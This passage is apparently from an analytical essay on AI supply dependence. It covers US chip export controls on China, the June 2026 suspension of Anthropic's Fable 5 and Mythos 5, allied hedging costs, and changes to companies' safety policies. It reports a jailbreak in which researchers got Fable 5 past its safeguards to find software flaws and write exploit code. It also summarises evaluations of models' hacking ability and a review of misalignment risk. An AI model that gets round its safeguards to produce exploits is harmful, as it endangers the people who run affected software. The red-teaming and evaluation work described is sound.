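Some companies were also hedging for themselves. Alibaba was in line for H200s while its subsidiary T-Head supplied 7 percent of the market, or roughly 140,000 chips in six months. Kunlunxin similarly grew out of the search company Baidu. A company that makes chips for its own data centres keeps all of their value in a cut-off year, unlike a maker that sells to others. In the worked example, such a company would break even at 0.3, the same point as the country. China's largest technology groups therefore have a motive for independence that a small AI developer with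 no chip division lacks. They also have a commercial motive, which American cloud companies share.

Beijing's import limits protect Chinese chipmakers from the return of foreign supply, the danger described in the worked example for any maker relying on its own government's promise. That promise was tested in July 2026, when the shortage of training chips was severe enough that officials considered letting in 200,000 H200s. They kept the exception small, made companies justify each purchase, and then held most of the chips at the border. Huawei and Cambricon could reasonably take this as a sign that their home market was safe.

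Beijing may have had other reasons, such as saving import approvals as a concession to offer in trade talks, or a real fear that Nvidia's chips contained a way to track them or switch them off. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, gives a simpler explanation in Technopolis News, which is that Beijing would rather build demand for its own industry than rely on better chips from Nvidia.

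### Why China is building its own chips

China was planning for chip independence before any of these rules existed. In 2014 the government set up a national investment fund for the chip industry, which raised about 139 billion yuan (more than $20 billion) in its first round. *Made in China 2025*, an industrial plan published the following year, became known for its goal of meeting 70 percent of the country's chip needs from domestic production by 2025. In 2021 the share was about 17 percent, including output from foreign-owned factories in China, according to the market researcher IC Insights. Huang told the Associated Press that Nvidia had about 95 percent of the Chinese market for AI chips before the controls (*Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall*, 2026). He had an interest in blaming the controls for Nvidia's losses, but nobody disputes that the company was dominant.

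Eight years of state funding had produced engineers, factories and a working AI chip, Huawei's Ascend 910, first launched in 2019, but few customers would choose that chip over Nvidia's. US restrictions on Huawei, which began in 2019, had already pushed China toward self-reliance. The 2022 controls helped most by supplying the buyers that China's industrial plans had failed to provide. Rhodium Group writes that the controls "turbocharged" the drive for self-reliance. That drive would have been much less advanced without the earlier state investment.

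Ordinary competition would have taken some of Nvidia's market anyway. Google has used AI chips of its own design since 2015, and Amazon sells access to its own, though neither company faces export controls. Big Chinese cloud companies would probably have done the same to save money. But ordinary competition does not explain why they asked for hundreds of thousands of H200s, or why Huawei's shipments nearly doubled in a year when Nvidia's chips were still better.

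Strict denial fits the early years best. From late 2023, Chinese companies could not legally buy a new American chip that was good for training, and for three months in 2025 they could not buy the H20 either. A developer in that position has to buy Chinese chips. In the worked example, this is the case where even a private chipmaker profits without help.

American restrictions are a weaker explanation for China's shift to its own chips in the first half of 2026. Washington had reopened sales of the H200, but Nvidia's shipments to China fell by 44 percent. TechNode reports that American restrictions continued to limit Nvidia's supplies, but Beijing was also keeping out H200s that Washington had approved. If China had wanted its own chips only because it could not get American ones, the reopened sales should have slowed its effort to make them, and they did not.

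The first is volatility. In July 2025, after the H20's return, Rhodium Group predicted that Chinese companies would use the opening to build up computing power and keep investing in Huawei's products, because they had learned over the previous three years to expect another crackdown. The same happened with the H200. In the worked example, a thaw that halved the yearly chance of denial from near 1 would still leave it well above the level at which a substitute is worth building. China had also paid for much of its substitute by then, which lowers that level further.

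The second account is that the United States never really stopped denying China advanced chip technology. The H200 was two generations old, and controls on the machines for making advanced chips stayed in force throughout. If Beijing cares most about China's ability to make its own best chips, it has faced steady refusal since 2022, and the changes to the rules on the H20 and H200 were minor. On this view, a perfectly predictable American policy with the same average strictness would have led to much the same result.

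The market data cannot show whether the denial of chips or the volatility of the rules drove China's switch to domestic chips, since both explanations predict that Beijing would reject the thaw. American officials' statements slightly support the volatility explanation. Lutnick said that the H20's return was meant to get Chinese developers "addicted to the American AI stack", meaning American chips and the software that goes with them. A buyer would conclude that the supplier intends to exploit this dependence later, whatever the rules now allow. But Rhodium Group calls it a core principle of Chinese national security not to leave the economy at the mercy of the country's chief rival, and a state with that principle would distrust even a consistently reliable supplier. Going by timing alone, it is most likely that the denial of chips started the large-scale switch and that doubt about future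 supply helped keep the thaw from reversing it.

### What the controls did to American suppliers

Controls can also separate two economies from the supplier's side. In the Federal Reserve Bank of New York staff report *Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling*, Crosignani, Han and colleagues (2024) studied what happened when the US government put Chinese companies on its export control lists. They used data on supply relationships to find each listed company's American suppliers and compared them, before and after the listing, with American firms that had no listed customers.

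Adjusted for market movements, the suppliers' share prices fell by about 2.5 percent around the announcements. The average supplier lost $857 million in market value, and together they lost about $130 billion. Their profits, employment and bank borrowing also fell. They became more likely to end relationships with Chinese customers, and the researchers found no sign that they made up for this with new partners at home or in friendly countries.

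The suppliers also dropped Chinese customers that no rule had targeted. They may have expected the lists to grow, which would make this an effect of uncertainty about future rules, like the one Handley and Limão found among Chinese exporters who feared higher tariffs. They may also have wanted to avoid the cost of checking who their customers really were. Either way, Chinese companies that had not been on any list had a reason to look for suppliers outside the United States.

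The study is a better guide to the cost of listing companies by name than to the cost of rules based on a chip's speed. Nvidia, the company most exposed to the chip rules, grew enormously in the same years because demand elsewhere exceeded what it could make. Kress said in November 2026 that the backlog of orders for newer chips would protect the company's revenue. A supplier that can sell every chip it makes loses little by refusing one customer, at least until the shortage ends.

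### The case that the controls work

Supporters of the controls can point to Chinese developers' continued dependence on American technology. By July 2025, Nvidia had shipped more than 3.6 million Blackwell chips that year, while estimates of Huawei's output for the whole year ranged from 200,000 to somewhat over 700,000 slower chips. A year later, Beijing was planning to let in H200s because of a shortage of training chips. According to Li's headline, Nvidia still led in frontier training even as domestic chips passed half the market. Shi Shenchang, a Shanghai lawyer who specialises in export controls, told Feng that Chinese chips were unlikely to fill the gap soon.

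Software adds to the dependence on Nvidia. Most AI developers write programs that use CUDA, Nvidia's software platform, which Rhodium Group judged far easier to deploy and maintain than Huawei's equivalent, CANN. A company that switches has to rewrite and test its code while its rivals carry on with their work. Huawei has been working on software to run CUDA programs on its Ascend chips. It took the same approach with phones, where its own operating system could run Android apps until developers had written new versions for it. If the translation works well, switching will take much less work, and Nvidia's advantage will depend on its hardware.

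The controls also had large gaps for most of their history, so their full effect may not have appeared yet. Rhodium Group notes that China had time to stockpile high-bandwidth memory, which every advanced AI chip needs, and that Japanese and Dutch companies kept servicing the machines that the Chinese manufacturer SMIC uses to make Huawei's chips. DeepSeek's R1, the 2025 model that many people took as proof that the controls had failed, was trained on Nvidia chips that Chinese companies could no longer legally buy.

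Smuggling was another gap. In *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, a report for the Center for a New American Security, Grunewald and Fist (2025) estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand controlled chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. Renting chips was probably a larger one. Technopolis News reports that every leading Chinese model shows signs of training on Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips, which Washington has never allowed into China, and quotes an export lawyer who thinks some of this training may have happened in data centres abroad. The bank Jefferies expects the November 2026 rule to cost Nvidia between $44 billion and $62 billion in revenue next year, while direct sales of licensed chips to China were running at less than $10 billion a year. The Jefferies figure is only a rough guide to how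 much computing power Chinese companies rent, because it may also include lost sales to other customers.

Smuggled and rented chips give Chinese developers the computing power that export rules are meant to deny them. But they also keep those developers dependent on American products, since a company that can rent Blackwell chips in Malaysia has little reason to struggle with Huawei's software. Washington still had leverage in November 2026 because it could threaten to take away computing power that Chinese developers were using every day. If the new rule works, it will also take away the cheapest alternative to domestic chips, and Chinese developers who had avoided Huawei will have to reconsider. This may be a good choice for a government that mainly wants to slow Chinese AI over the next few years, because Huawei cannot make up the loss quickly, but it is a poor one for a government that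 wants influence over China in ten years.

### The case for selling

People who want to sell China more chips point to the years before 2022. China already had its chip fund and industrial plan, but its AI developers still bought almost all their chips from Nvidia, because those chips were better and the developers' code already ran on them. Every purchase kept a developer on American software and took a customer away from Huawei, which needed sales to pay for research and users to find faults in its products. Rhodium Group's analysts doubt that the strategy can still succeed, but accept that it "was arguably viable" before October 2022. The companies' requests in 2026 suggest that much of this demand remains.

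The strongest version of the argument combines chip sales with strict controls on chipmaking machines. China could then buy good chips, but its own chipmakers would face both a superior rival and a shortage of tools. Rhodium Group expected the Trump administration to settle on this combination, and the controls on machines did stay in place. The combination would also suit Nvidia, which wants to sell chips and has no reason to want Huawei's factories to improve.

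Beijing's response in 2026 is the main evidence against the argument that selling chips to China keeps it dependent on American suppliers. The argument assumes that Chinese companies choose their own suppliers, but they do not. The state let in roughly enough H200s to help its leading developers with training and blocked the rest to protect its chipmakers from competition. Selling under these conditions eases China's shortage without taking many customers from Huawei. Supporters can reply that Washington made the offer too late, after three years of denial had persuaded Beijing to build its own chips, and that it undermined the offer by announcing that the aim was to get China addicted. Both replies imply that it is hard to make a believable promise of access to a country one has recently cut off.

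The offer also gave China a reason to keep investing in its own chips. Under what Rhodium Group calls a "sliding scale", the United States would release better chips as Huawei's improved, so that Nvidia could always compete. Progress at Huawei would then bring China both a better domestic chip and permission to buy a better American one. Even a government that only wanted a steady supply from Nvidia would have reason to fund Huawei's next design.

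## The June 2026 suspension of two Anthropic models

China was reacting to years of tightening restrictions, so its response is poor evidence of the effect of unpredictability alone. The order against Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 is better evidence because it reached customers in allied countries who had never lost access to American models because of an export rule. Fable 5 was freely available until 12 June and again from 1 July, much as American soybeans were before and after the 1973 embargo.

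### From the order to the restoration

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. Both use the same underlying model. Fable 5 is meant for general use and has strong safeguards against dangerous requests. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of partners doing defensive cybersecurity work.

The directive arrived at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It was an "is-informed letter", which the Commerce Department uses to tell a single company that it needs a licence. The letter, signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, required a licence before any foreign person anywhere could use either model, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone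 but kept its older models available.

On 26 June a second letter exempted "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff from the requirement for Mythos 5. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reported that more than 100 companies and federal agencies, all based in the United States, got the model back. Fable 5 stayed blocked until the government lifted the controls on 30 June. It returned the next day, but Anthropic was still negotiating access to Mythos 5 for its international partners.

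The Commerce Department's letter was the first to treat a model itself, rather than its weights or source code, as controlled technology, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's client note *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The department had also told industry in advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using cloud software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code changes hands. Companies had relied on those opinions for years, which makes them a commitment in the sense used here. The letter contradicted them while they were still on the department's website. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that some legislators thought it had none.

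### The government's reasons and Anthropic's objection

Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) noted at the time that the government had not published the letter. Anthropic said the letter gave no details of the security concern. Officials said they feared that hostile actors could "jailbreak" the models, meaning bypass their safeguards.

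A report by Amazon researchers seems to have triggered the suspension. They had prompted Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one. When Anthropic later tested the same tasks on other models, several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities, and every model tested could write the exploit demonstration. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the technique more than 99 percent of the time but also blocks more harmless coding requests.

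Other accounts of the motive circulated. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, relays a single-sourced report that officials worried a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos and might copy its abilities. Anthropic says nobody raised this with the company. Froman, in *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance*, adds two other accounts. One is that Anthropic had shared a powerful version with a South Korean telecoms company without White House permission. The other is that the order continued a quarrel over Anthropic's refusal to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. The motive matters to foreign customers because, if the order was part of a feud with one company, they could protect themselves by switching to another American developer. If it was a response to what the model could do, any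 sufficiently capable American model might be next. The second reading has some support, since in late June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to vetted partners at the government's request (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*).

Anthropic argued that a narrow jailbreak was no reason to recall a model deployed to hundreds of millions of people, and that applying this standard generally would stop nearly all new releases. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but said it should do so through a process set out in law and based on technical facts.

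Hoefer calls this an argument about incremental risk. On that view, the government should restrict a model only if it lets an adversary do something that other available tools would not. The alternative is to restrict any model with a sufficiently dangerous capability, whatever else is on the market. Hoefer thinks critics dismiss this alternative too easily, since nobody can take back a capability once it has spread, and waiting for proof may mean acting too late. Mythos-class models are unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. On 12 June, officials had a report that someone had got past the safeguards, and they had little time to judge how serious it was.

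The lack of notice is also easier to defend here than in a trade dispute. If the government had announced on Friday that access would end in a month, a hostile user would have had a month to extract whatever it wanted. A government that believes a model is dangerous cannot give its allies the kind of warning that would let them put off building a substitute, and allies should not expect such warning in the next emergency either.

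Security is a weaker explanation for why allies had to wait. Within two weeks the department had found a way to exempt named institutions, but it exempted only American ones. It could have put a British or Canadian cyber-defence agency on the first list without checking the nationality of millions of users.

### How the order treated allies

The Diffusion Framework had at least ranked countries by how much Washington trusted them, whereas the June letter put Canadians and Russians in the same category. *Emergency Pod* (Schneider, 2026), a podcast recorded that week, included the complaint that Canadians could not use the models while the chips used to make such models could still reach China through loopholes.

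Allies also had no published criteria, so a foreign ministry could not tell which capability had prompted the suspension, whether the next release would be suspended too, or how a user could qualify for an exemption. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that continuity plans usually cover a supplier that fails, but contracts seldom give customers a remedy when a government orders the supplier to stop. Buying through a different cloud company did not help, because the duty to comply fell on Anthropic and customers of every cloud platform lost the models together. One Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued the US government, arguing among other things that the order exceeded its legal authority.

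Kydland and Prescott's theory does not fit this episode well. In their flood-plain example, the government goes back on its word without having learned anything new, whereas the Commerce Department acted on a report it had just received. The difference matters little in practice to a customer abroad, who cannot see what the government has learned.

### What people said in June

Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said that nobody had done anything wrong, but that countries would be at fault if they did not "build out and diversify", according to *Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney warns U.S. restrictions on new Anthropic AI* (Gillies and Ma, 2026). At the G7 summit in France a few days later, President Emmanuel Macron welcomed American recognition that advanced models could be dangerous but called the response "strictly nationalist". He also warned that American AI companies could lose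 value if access could be switched off at will, and promised more money for French AI, as Newsday (2026) reported. His immediate aim was to get access back, and he discussed with leaders and executives how to deploy the most advanced models through trusted partners, according to Bloomberg Government's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026).

*The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026) reports that legislators in Finland, France and Britain called for European models, and that the German MEP Sergey Lagodinsky proposed that the EU pool computing power with Canada, Australia, Singapore and the United Kingdom. Sandra Wachter, who studies technology regulation at Oxford, told Nolan that everybody had known about Europe's dependence but had never felt it. She doubted that closing a gap of a few percentage points in capability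 would justify an all-out race. Three days after the order, the French AI and Digital Council, an official advisory body, published *Dependence Day?* (2026), which called the order a significant step towards making such cut-offs normal.

Companies used the order to advertise their models. Graylin and Rosenwasser note that the Chinese developer Z.ai released its open-weight model GLM-5.2 the next day, promoting it as available across borders, and that Japan's Sakana offered a model "without the risk of export controls". They present these releases as responses to the order, but large models can't be trained overnight, so the order could have changed little beyond the timing and marketing.

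### What they have done since

Only Macron mentioned money in these June reactions, and Newsday's report gives no amount. Several of the largest plans that commentators now cite as responses to the order came before it.

| Programme | Date | Size | Relation to the June order |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK Sovereign AI Unit, investment phase | April 2026 | £500 million | Earlier |
| EU Technological Sovereignty Package | 3 June 2026 | €422 billion sought over ten years | Nine days earlier |
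| Canada's AI for All strategy | 4 June 2026 | More than 2 billion Canadian dollars | Eight days earlier |
| Microsoft's deal with Mistral | July 2026 | Billions of dollars | Later; the buyer is American |
| Mistral's European data-centre plan | August 2026 | Up to 1 gigawatt by 2030 | Later; a company target |
| South Korea's science budget for 2027 | 2 December 2026 | 9.4 trillion won for AI | Later; no stated link |

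The date of Canada's strategy comes from a reading list by Carleton University's IRRG (2026). The European package mostly sets a target. When the order came, the Commission had not decided how to finance it, and the package's two main laws were still proposals. Under the draft rules, only about a tenth of cloud contracts would have to meet a strong European sovereignty standard. Cristina Caffarra, an economist who campaigns for European technology, called the package "very feeble" and blamed pressure from Washington.

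The clearest commercial response came from an American company, Microsoft, which agreed in July to put billions of dollars into the European computing capacity of Mistral, the French developer that many European politicians named in June. Hsiao (2026), in *Microsoft's multibillion-dollar Mistral deal gives regulated industries European alternative to US-controlled AI*, explains the deal as an answer to customers who want advanced AI without giving American-run infrastructure control of their data. The deal improves Europe's outside option by strengthening a European supplier, but Mistral's growth now depends partly on Microsoft. In August Mistral set out plans for up to a gigawatt of capacity in Europe by 2030, according to ServerNews' *Концепция европейского ИИ-суверенитета Mistral AI включает создание 1 ГВт мощностей* (2026), whose headline adds that Mistral's sovereignty offer includes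 Chinese models.

South Korea's budget is the largest sum a legislature has approved since the order. 김 (2026), in *[AI는 지금] AI 3강에 9.4조 쏟는 한국…경쟁국 전략은*, describes it as a record that supports the country's ambition to rank third globally in AI. That ambition would explain the budget even if Washington had never blocked a model.

More generally, governments have promised far more than they have funded. The World Economic Forum's *What does it take to build a competitive sovereign AI ecosystem?* (2026) counted more than 60 countries with a national AI strategy in September, but only a handful had backed theirs with dedicated investment in national computing power. Carney was visiting Europe that month, and McElroy's *As Trump's America goes it alone on AI* (2026) interpreted the trip as reflecting the idea that middle powers must find a way around American unilateralism. Six months is a short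 time for governments to change their spending. They usually settle their budgets once a year, and the 2027 budgets are the first in which they could respond in full.

Purchases of open-weight models have risen, but for reasons that predate the suspension. On OpenRouter, a service that routes requests to many models, Chinese open-weight models went from under 2 percent of traffic in late 2024 to about 61 percent of usage among the top models in 2026, according to Graylin and Rosenwasser. They published that figure on the day Fable 5 returned, so the order can explain very little of the increase. Open models are cheap, and American start-ups, which have no foreign supplier to fear, also use them heavily. In a survey of founders backed by the investor Y Combinator, nearly half the responding companies ran most of their production work on open models.

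### The view that the damage is overstated

An interruption as short as the one in June would not justify even a cheap hedge. In the running example, the open-weight fallback is worth its cost once the chance of a cut-off exceeds 0.1, or about 37 lost days in an average year. The larger substitute is worth its cost only above about 110 lost days. The June interruption lasted nineteen days, and it harmed customers less than a complete cut-off would have, because Anthropic's older models kept working and Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days.

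These figures are based on the assumption that losses build up evenly, but an organisation whose software stops mid-task may lose more on the first day than in the following week. Woodward and Rogoyski report that some businesses were already using the new models in their daily operations.

Investors do not seem to have feared a lasting loss of customers. Bove noted in July that the risk of another shutdown hung over Anthropic's plan to sell shares. But when the company went public on 19 November, the market valued it at about $1.75 trillion (Associated Press, *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*, November 2026), up from $965 billion in its May funding round. However, a share price reflects expected revenue from all countries, so fast growth at home could hide the effect of foreign customers leaving or never signing up.

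Woodward and Rogoyski consider whether the June suspension was an aberration. Access came back within weeks, and American developers earn more and more of their revenue abroad, which gives their government a reason not to cut foreigners off. They answer that governments tend to reuse a power once they have shown it works. As signs of a settled practice, they also cite a June executive order that set up government review of advanced models before release, and reports that other developers have accepted government approval of customers for their most advanced systems. NCUSCR, an American body concerned with relations with China, reported after the restoration that lawmakers and regulators were still weighing export controls and licensing requirements for models. On this evidence the suspension order is unlikely to be the last, but a general cut-off of allies lasting months remains improbable,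 and a buyer would need to take the risk of such a cut-off seriously before paying for much independence.

James Lewis of CEPA, a think tank on transatlantic affairs, thinks the threat to national security was exaggerated but the harm to American reliability was not. He thinks European and Asian customers are already looking for less erratic suppliers, and he expects them to choose China over Europe.

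### What a country can afford

How far customers go toward independence depends on what their money can buy. Woodward and Rogoyski think most states can afford to run models, but almost none can afford to train the best ones.

| Form of independence | Woodward and Rogoyski's cost estimate | Risk it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Running open-weight or licensed models on domestic machines | Tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars | Losing access to a foreign model |
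| Adapting open-weight models to national languages and needs | Under $10 million per model | Neglect by the global market |
| Testing models and training staff to operate them | Tens of millions of dollars a year | Being unable to judge or use what is available |
| Legal control over data | Modest | Foreign access to sensitive information |
| Training frontier models | Over $1 billion per training run by 2027, plus $3–5 billion for a cluster of 100,000 chips | Permanent dependence on foreign developers |

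Their cost estimates are order-of-magnitude figures, as they acknowledge, but the gap between the last row and the others is large enough that even big errors would not close it.

Small states can afford more by pooling resources. The EU wants to fund four or five "gigafactories" with about 100,000 AI chips each, though the chips would still be imported. Colossus 2, the data centre that SpaceX uses for AI, has about 550,000. Britain has expanded its public computing capacity tenfold in a year, but a single frontier training cluster draws 25 to 35 times as much power as its largest AI supercomputer, Isambard-AI, which draws about 5 megawatts.

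A country with less money could train a weaker model later. Woodward and Rogoyski cite research showing that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, if a leading developer spends $1 billion on a training run, a country with $100 million could match the result a little over two years later, and one with $10 million would need nearly four and a half years. If efficiency improved sixfold a year, the delays would shrink to about 1.3 and 2.6 years. Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) quotes researcher Nathan Lambert's estimate that open-weight models trail the frontier by six to nine months. A government that spent $100 million on its own general-purpose model would therefore probably get a worse model than it could download for free. These estimates leave out falling hardware prices, which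 would help the country, and the experience of the leading laboratories, which it could not buy.

### How much leverage survives

Countries that hedge sensibly will therefore stop well short of full independence. In the running example, moving from the open-weight fallback to the larger substitute adds 10 in a cut-off year but costs 11 more every year, so it is not worthwhile even if the cut-off is certain. The country keeps the open-weight fallback, and the supplier's leverage falls from 80 to 40 and stays there.

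The supplier's remaining leverage depends on what the model is used for. Routine work, such as sorting security logs or reviewing code, does not need the best model, but finding and exploiting new flaws may. In July 2026 British and American government evaluators tested Kimi K3, then the most capable open-weight model, on 41 recent vulnerabilities in a widely used piece of browser software. It never achieved the most serious kind of break-in, while the best closed models did so on an average of about 20 of the 41. On a simulated company network, Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, and the strongest closed models did so in six or seven. The evaluators had switched off the closed models' safeguards, so ordinary customers would have seen a smaller difference. Newer open and closed models have been released since. If the gap persists, an allied country's cyber-defence agency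 will remain far more dependent on Washington than its tax office will.

Hedging can also move the dependence to another product. Moonshot AI, the Chinese maker of Kimi K3, recommends running it on 64 or more AI chips, which in most countries would be American. A letter from Washington cannot stop chips that a country already owns, so a cut-off would take years to hurt instead of days. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, about 70 percent of the national AI projects in one index involve a foreign partner, and four-fifths of those partners are American. *Sovereign AI promises independence, but often deepens reliance on US vendors* (Chang, 2026) summarises a Stanford report that reached a similar conclusion about "sovereign" products from Nvidia, Microsoft and OpenAI. Buyers gain control over where their data is stored and which law applies to it, but not over the underlying technology.

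The United Arab Emirates is an example of US leverage over a rich customer. It has reportedly invested about $148 billion in AI since early 2024 and has its own family of open-weight models, but to secure American chips it accepted US export conditions and limits on its cooperation with China.

### Chinese open-weight models as insurance

Open-weight models are a cheap hedge only as long as somebody keeps publishing good ones, and most of the strongest now come from China. Once a company has published a model's weights, anyone who has saved a copy can keep using it. Publication is therefore a nearly perfect commitment device for that version, like building GPS satellites without the ability to blur their signal, but it does not bind anyone to publish the next one.

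On 16 October 2026 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (October 2026), the draft would cover deploying restricted models overseas but not accessing them through websites, apps or programming interfaces. It would exempt technology that is already public and simplify licensing for open-source exports. The commerce ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse. Until the final list takes effect, exporters must register in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (October 2026).

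The draft is much gentler than the June letter. Beijing published it in advance and left existing models alone. But officials can still refuse to grant a simplified licence. Woodward and Rogoyski had warned in August that Beijing might change course if, for example, somebody used a Chinese model to attack Chinese interests.

The US government could also close this route. In July there were reports that it was considering restrictions on Chinese open-weight models. Microsoft, Nvidia and Meta were among the companies that signed a statement defending open models, while OpenAI and Anthropic raised concerns with officials about Chinese ones. If the United States pressed its allies to adopt similar restrictions, one government would control both their main supply of models and their backup.

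In the running example, let r be the chance that the open-weight fallback is useless when American supply stops. If a cut-off is as likely as not, the more expensive domestic or regional model becomes the better choice once r exceeds 0.3. A country that thinks Washington and Beijing might both restrict exports in the same crisis could easily put r above that, and would then have reason to pay for the model that looked wasteful before.

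Woodward and Rogoyski advise storing the weights domestically, with enough machines to run them, instead of relying on a hosting service that somebody could shut down. But if Chinese releases stopped, a stored model that was six to nine months behind the frontier would be eighteen to twenty-one months behind a year later.

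## Voluntary safety commitments by AI companies

A country that doubts its model supplier can store open weights as a fallback, but it has no fallback if a developer doesn't keep its promise to be careful with its own models. Since 2023 the leading developers have made such promises in published safety policies. A company names a level of ability at which a model would become dangerous, says what safeguards it will have in place by then, and keeps the right to revise both. In the post announcing the latest rewrite of its policy, Anthropic (2026) called these promises "conditional, or if-then, commitments".

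OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two thresholds, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model counts as High in biology and chemistry if it gives novices meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical weapon. OpenAI promises not to release such a model until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI must have safeguards in place during development.

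Legislators who trust AI companies' voluntary safety policies may see less need for a law. A rival deciding how cautious to be will look at what other companies have promised, and a bank or hospital that builds on a model relies on the developer to keep it hard to misuse. Employees rely on the policies too. Anthropic hoped its policy would be an "internal forcing function" that made staff treat safeguards as a condition of launching a model. The company's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lets staff report suspected breaches anonymously.

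### Why the promise gets harder to keep

Suppose a company can gain 10 in goodwill from regulators and recruits by promising to stop development if a model crosses a dangerous threshold. Stopping would cost it 40, and it sees a one-in-five chance of having to stop. The expected cost is 8, so the company makes the promise and means it. If a model then crosses the threshold, the company already has the goodwill and faces the full cost of 40. It will keep its word only if breaking it would cost more than 40 in fines, lost trust and departing staff. The government in the flood-plain example faced the same problem, but the company can escape its commitment more easily because it decides for itself whether a model has crossed the threshold and can rewrite the policy beforehand.

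Much of the cost of stopping comes from rivals that carry on. Suppose stopping would cost a company 10 if every rival stopped too and more than 15 if it stopped alone, while breaking its word would cost 15. It would keep a promise to stop alongside its rivals but break a promise to stop alone. A company that knows this has an honest reason to promise only that it will stop if its rivals do.

### Anthropic's revisions

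Anthropic published its first safety policy in September 2023 and had issued eight revised versions by July 2026. Until February 2026, its central promise did not depend on what anyone else did. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still committed the company not to train or release a model that could cause a catastrophe until its safeguards kept the risk acceptable.

The early revisions mostly concerned testing. In October 2024 Anthropic lengthened the interval between full rounds of tests from three months to six, because the shorter interval had led teams to prioritize frequency over quality. It also replaced tests chosen in advance with a general requirement to show that a model was well below a threshold. In March 2025 it dropped a promise to define the tests for the next safety level by the time it had models at the current one.

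Anthropic's third safety level, ASL-3, includes protection against theft of a model's weights. On 14 May 2025, the company decided that this protection need not stop sophisticated insiders. Previously, the only insiders it had excluded were highly sophisticated ones working for a foreign state. Its stated reason was that few employees could steal a model and that a biological attack was more likely to come from one of many users who had got round the safeguards. That may be right, but better measurement does not explain the change. Anthropic narrowed the requirement just before it had to meet it, when it activated ASL-3 for the first time that same month, and time inconsistency predicts a revision at that point.

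In February 2026 Anthropic gave up the unconditional promise. Its policy now separates what the company plans to do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says of the industry recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Anthropic explained that the danger depends on all developers, so if a careful company stopped alone, careless ones would set the pace. Its thresholds had also proved ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but those tests could not show that the risk was high either. Slower laboratory trials finished only after more powerful models had come out.

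Anthropic added that the strictest safeguards might be impossible for one company to achieve. It cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that protecting model weights from the most capable states was "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined the higher safety levels loosely enough to make compliance easy, but it thought this would undermine the policy's purpose, so it chose to change the text before reaching those levels. That is more honest than waiting and breaking the promise, but it also means that nobody will find out whether the company would have kept it.

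In place of the old promise, Anthropic publishes goals that it grades itself on and does not treat as "hard commitments". It also publishes a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. It must get an outside review of a report if the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to hold the company to its mission, asks for one, or if a model can largely automate AI research and the public version of the report leaves out important information. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, has reviewed part of one report. In *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026), it guessed that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. But it found the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Such disclosure lets outsiders disagree in public but gives them no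 power to stop a release.

Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July. Some changes strengthened it. For example, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to hold the company to its mission, gained the power to approve outside reviewers and ask for reviews. Others weakened it, including one that guaranteed the unredacted risk reports to at least 200 employees instead of all staff with regular clearance. Anthropic also twice rewrote its definition of automated AI research, which it admits "has proven difficult to operationalize". The board approves each revision after consulting the trust, and the company may publish a new version on the day it takes effect.

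### OpenAI reaches its own threshold

OpenAI has had to apply the strictest part of its policy to a real model. In its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), the company promised to continue developing a model only if its risk, after safeguards, was "high" or below. The 2025 version told OpenAI to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique published that April, pointed out that the company had not yet worked out what those safeguards would be. OpenAI had postponed the most demanding part of its promise until the time when it would be most tempted to accept weak safeguards.

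The 2025 revision tightened one threshold. In 2023, a model was Critical in cybersecurity if it could find and exploit unknown flaws "across all software projects" without human help. From 2025, it only had to do so in many well-protected critical systems, so the promise would take effect sooner. But OpenAI loosened other parts. It had tested every model for its ability to persuade people, and it removed persuasion from the list of risks it tracked. Fortune (2025) reported criticism that testing for disinformation had gone from mandatory to voluntary.

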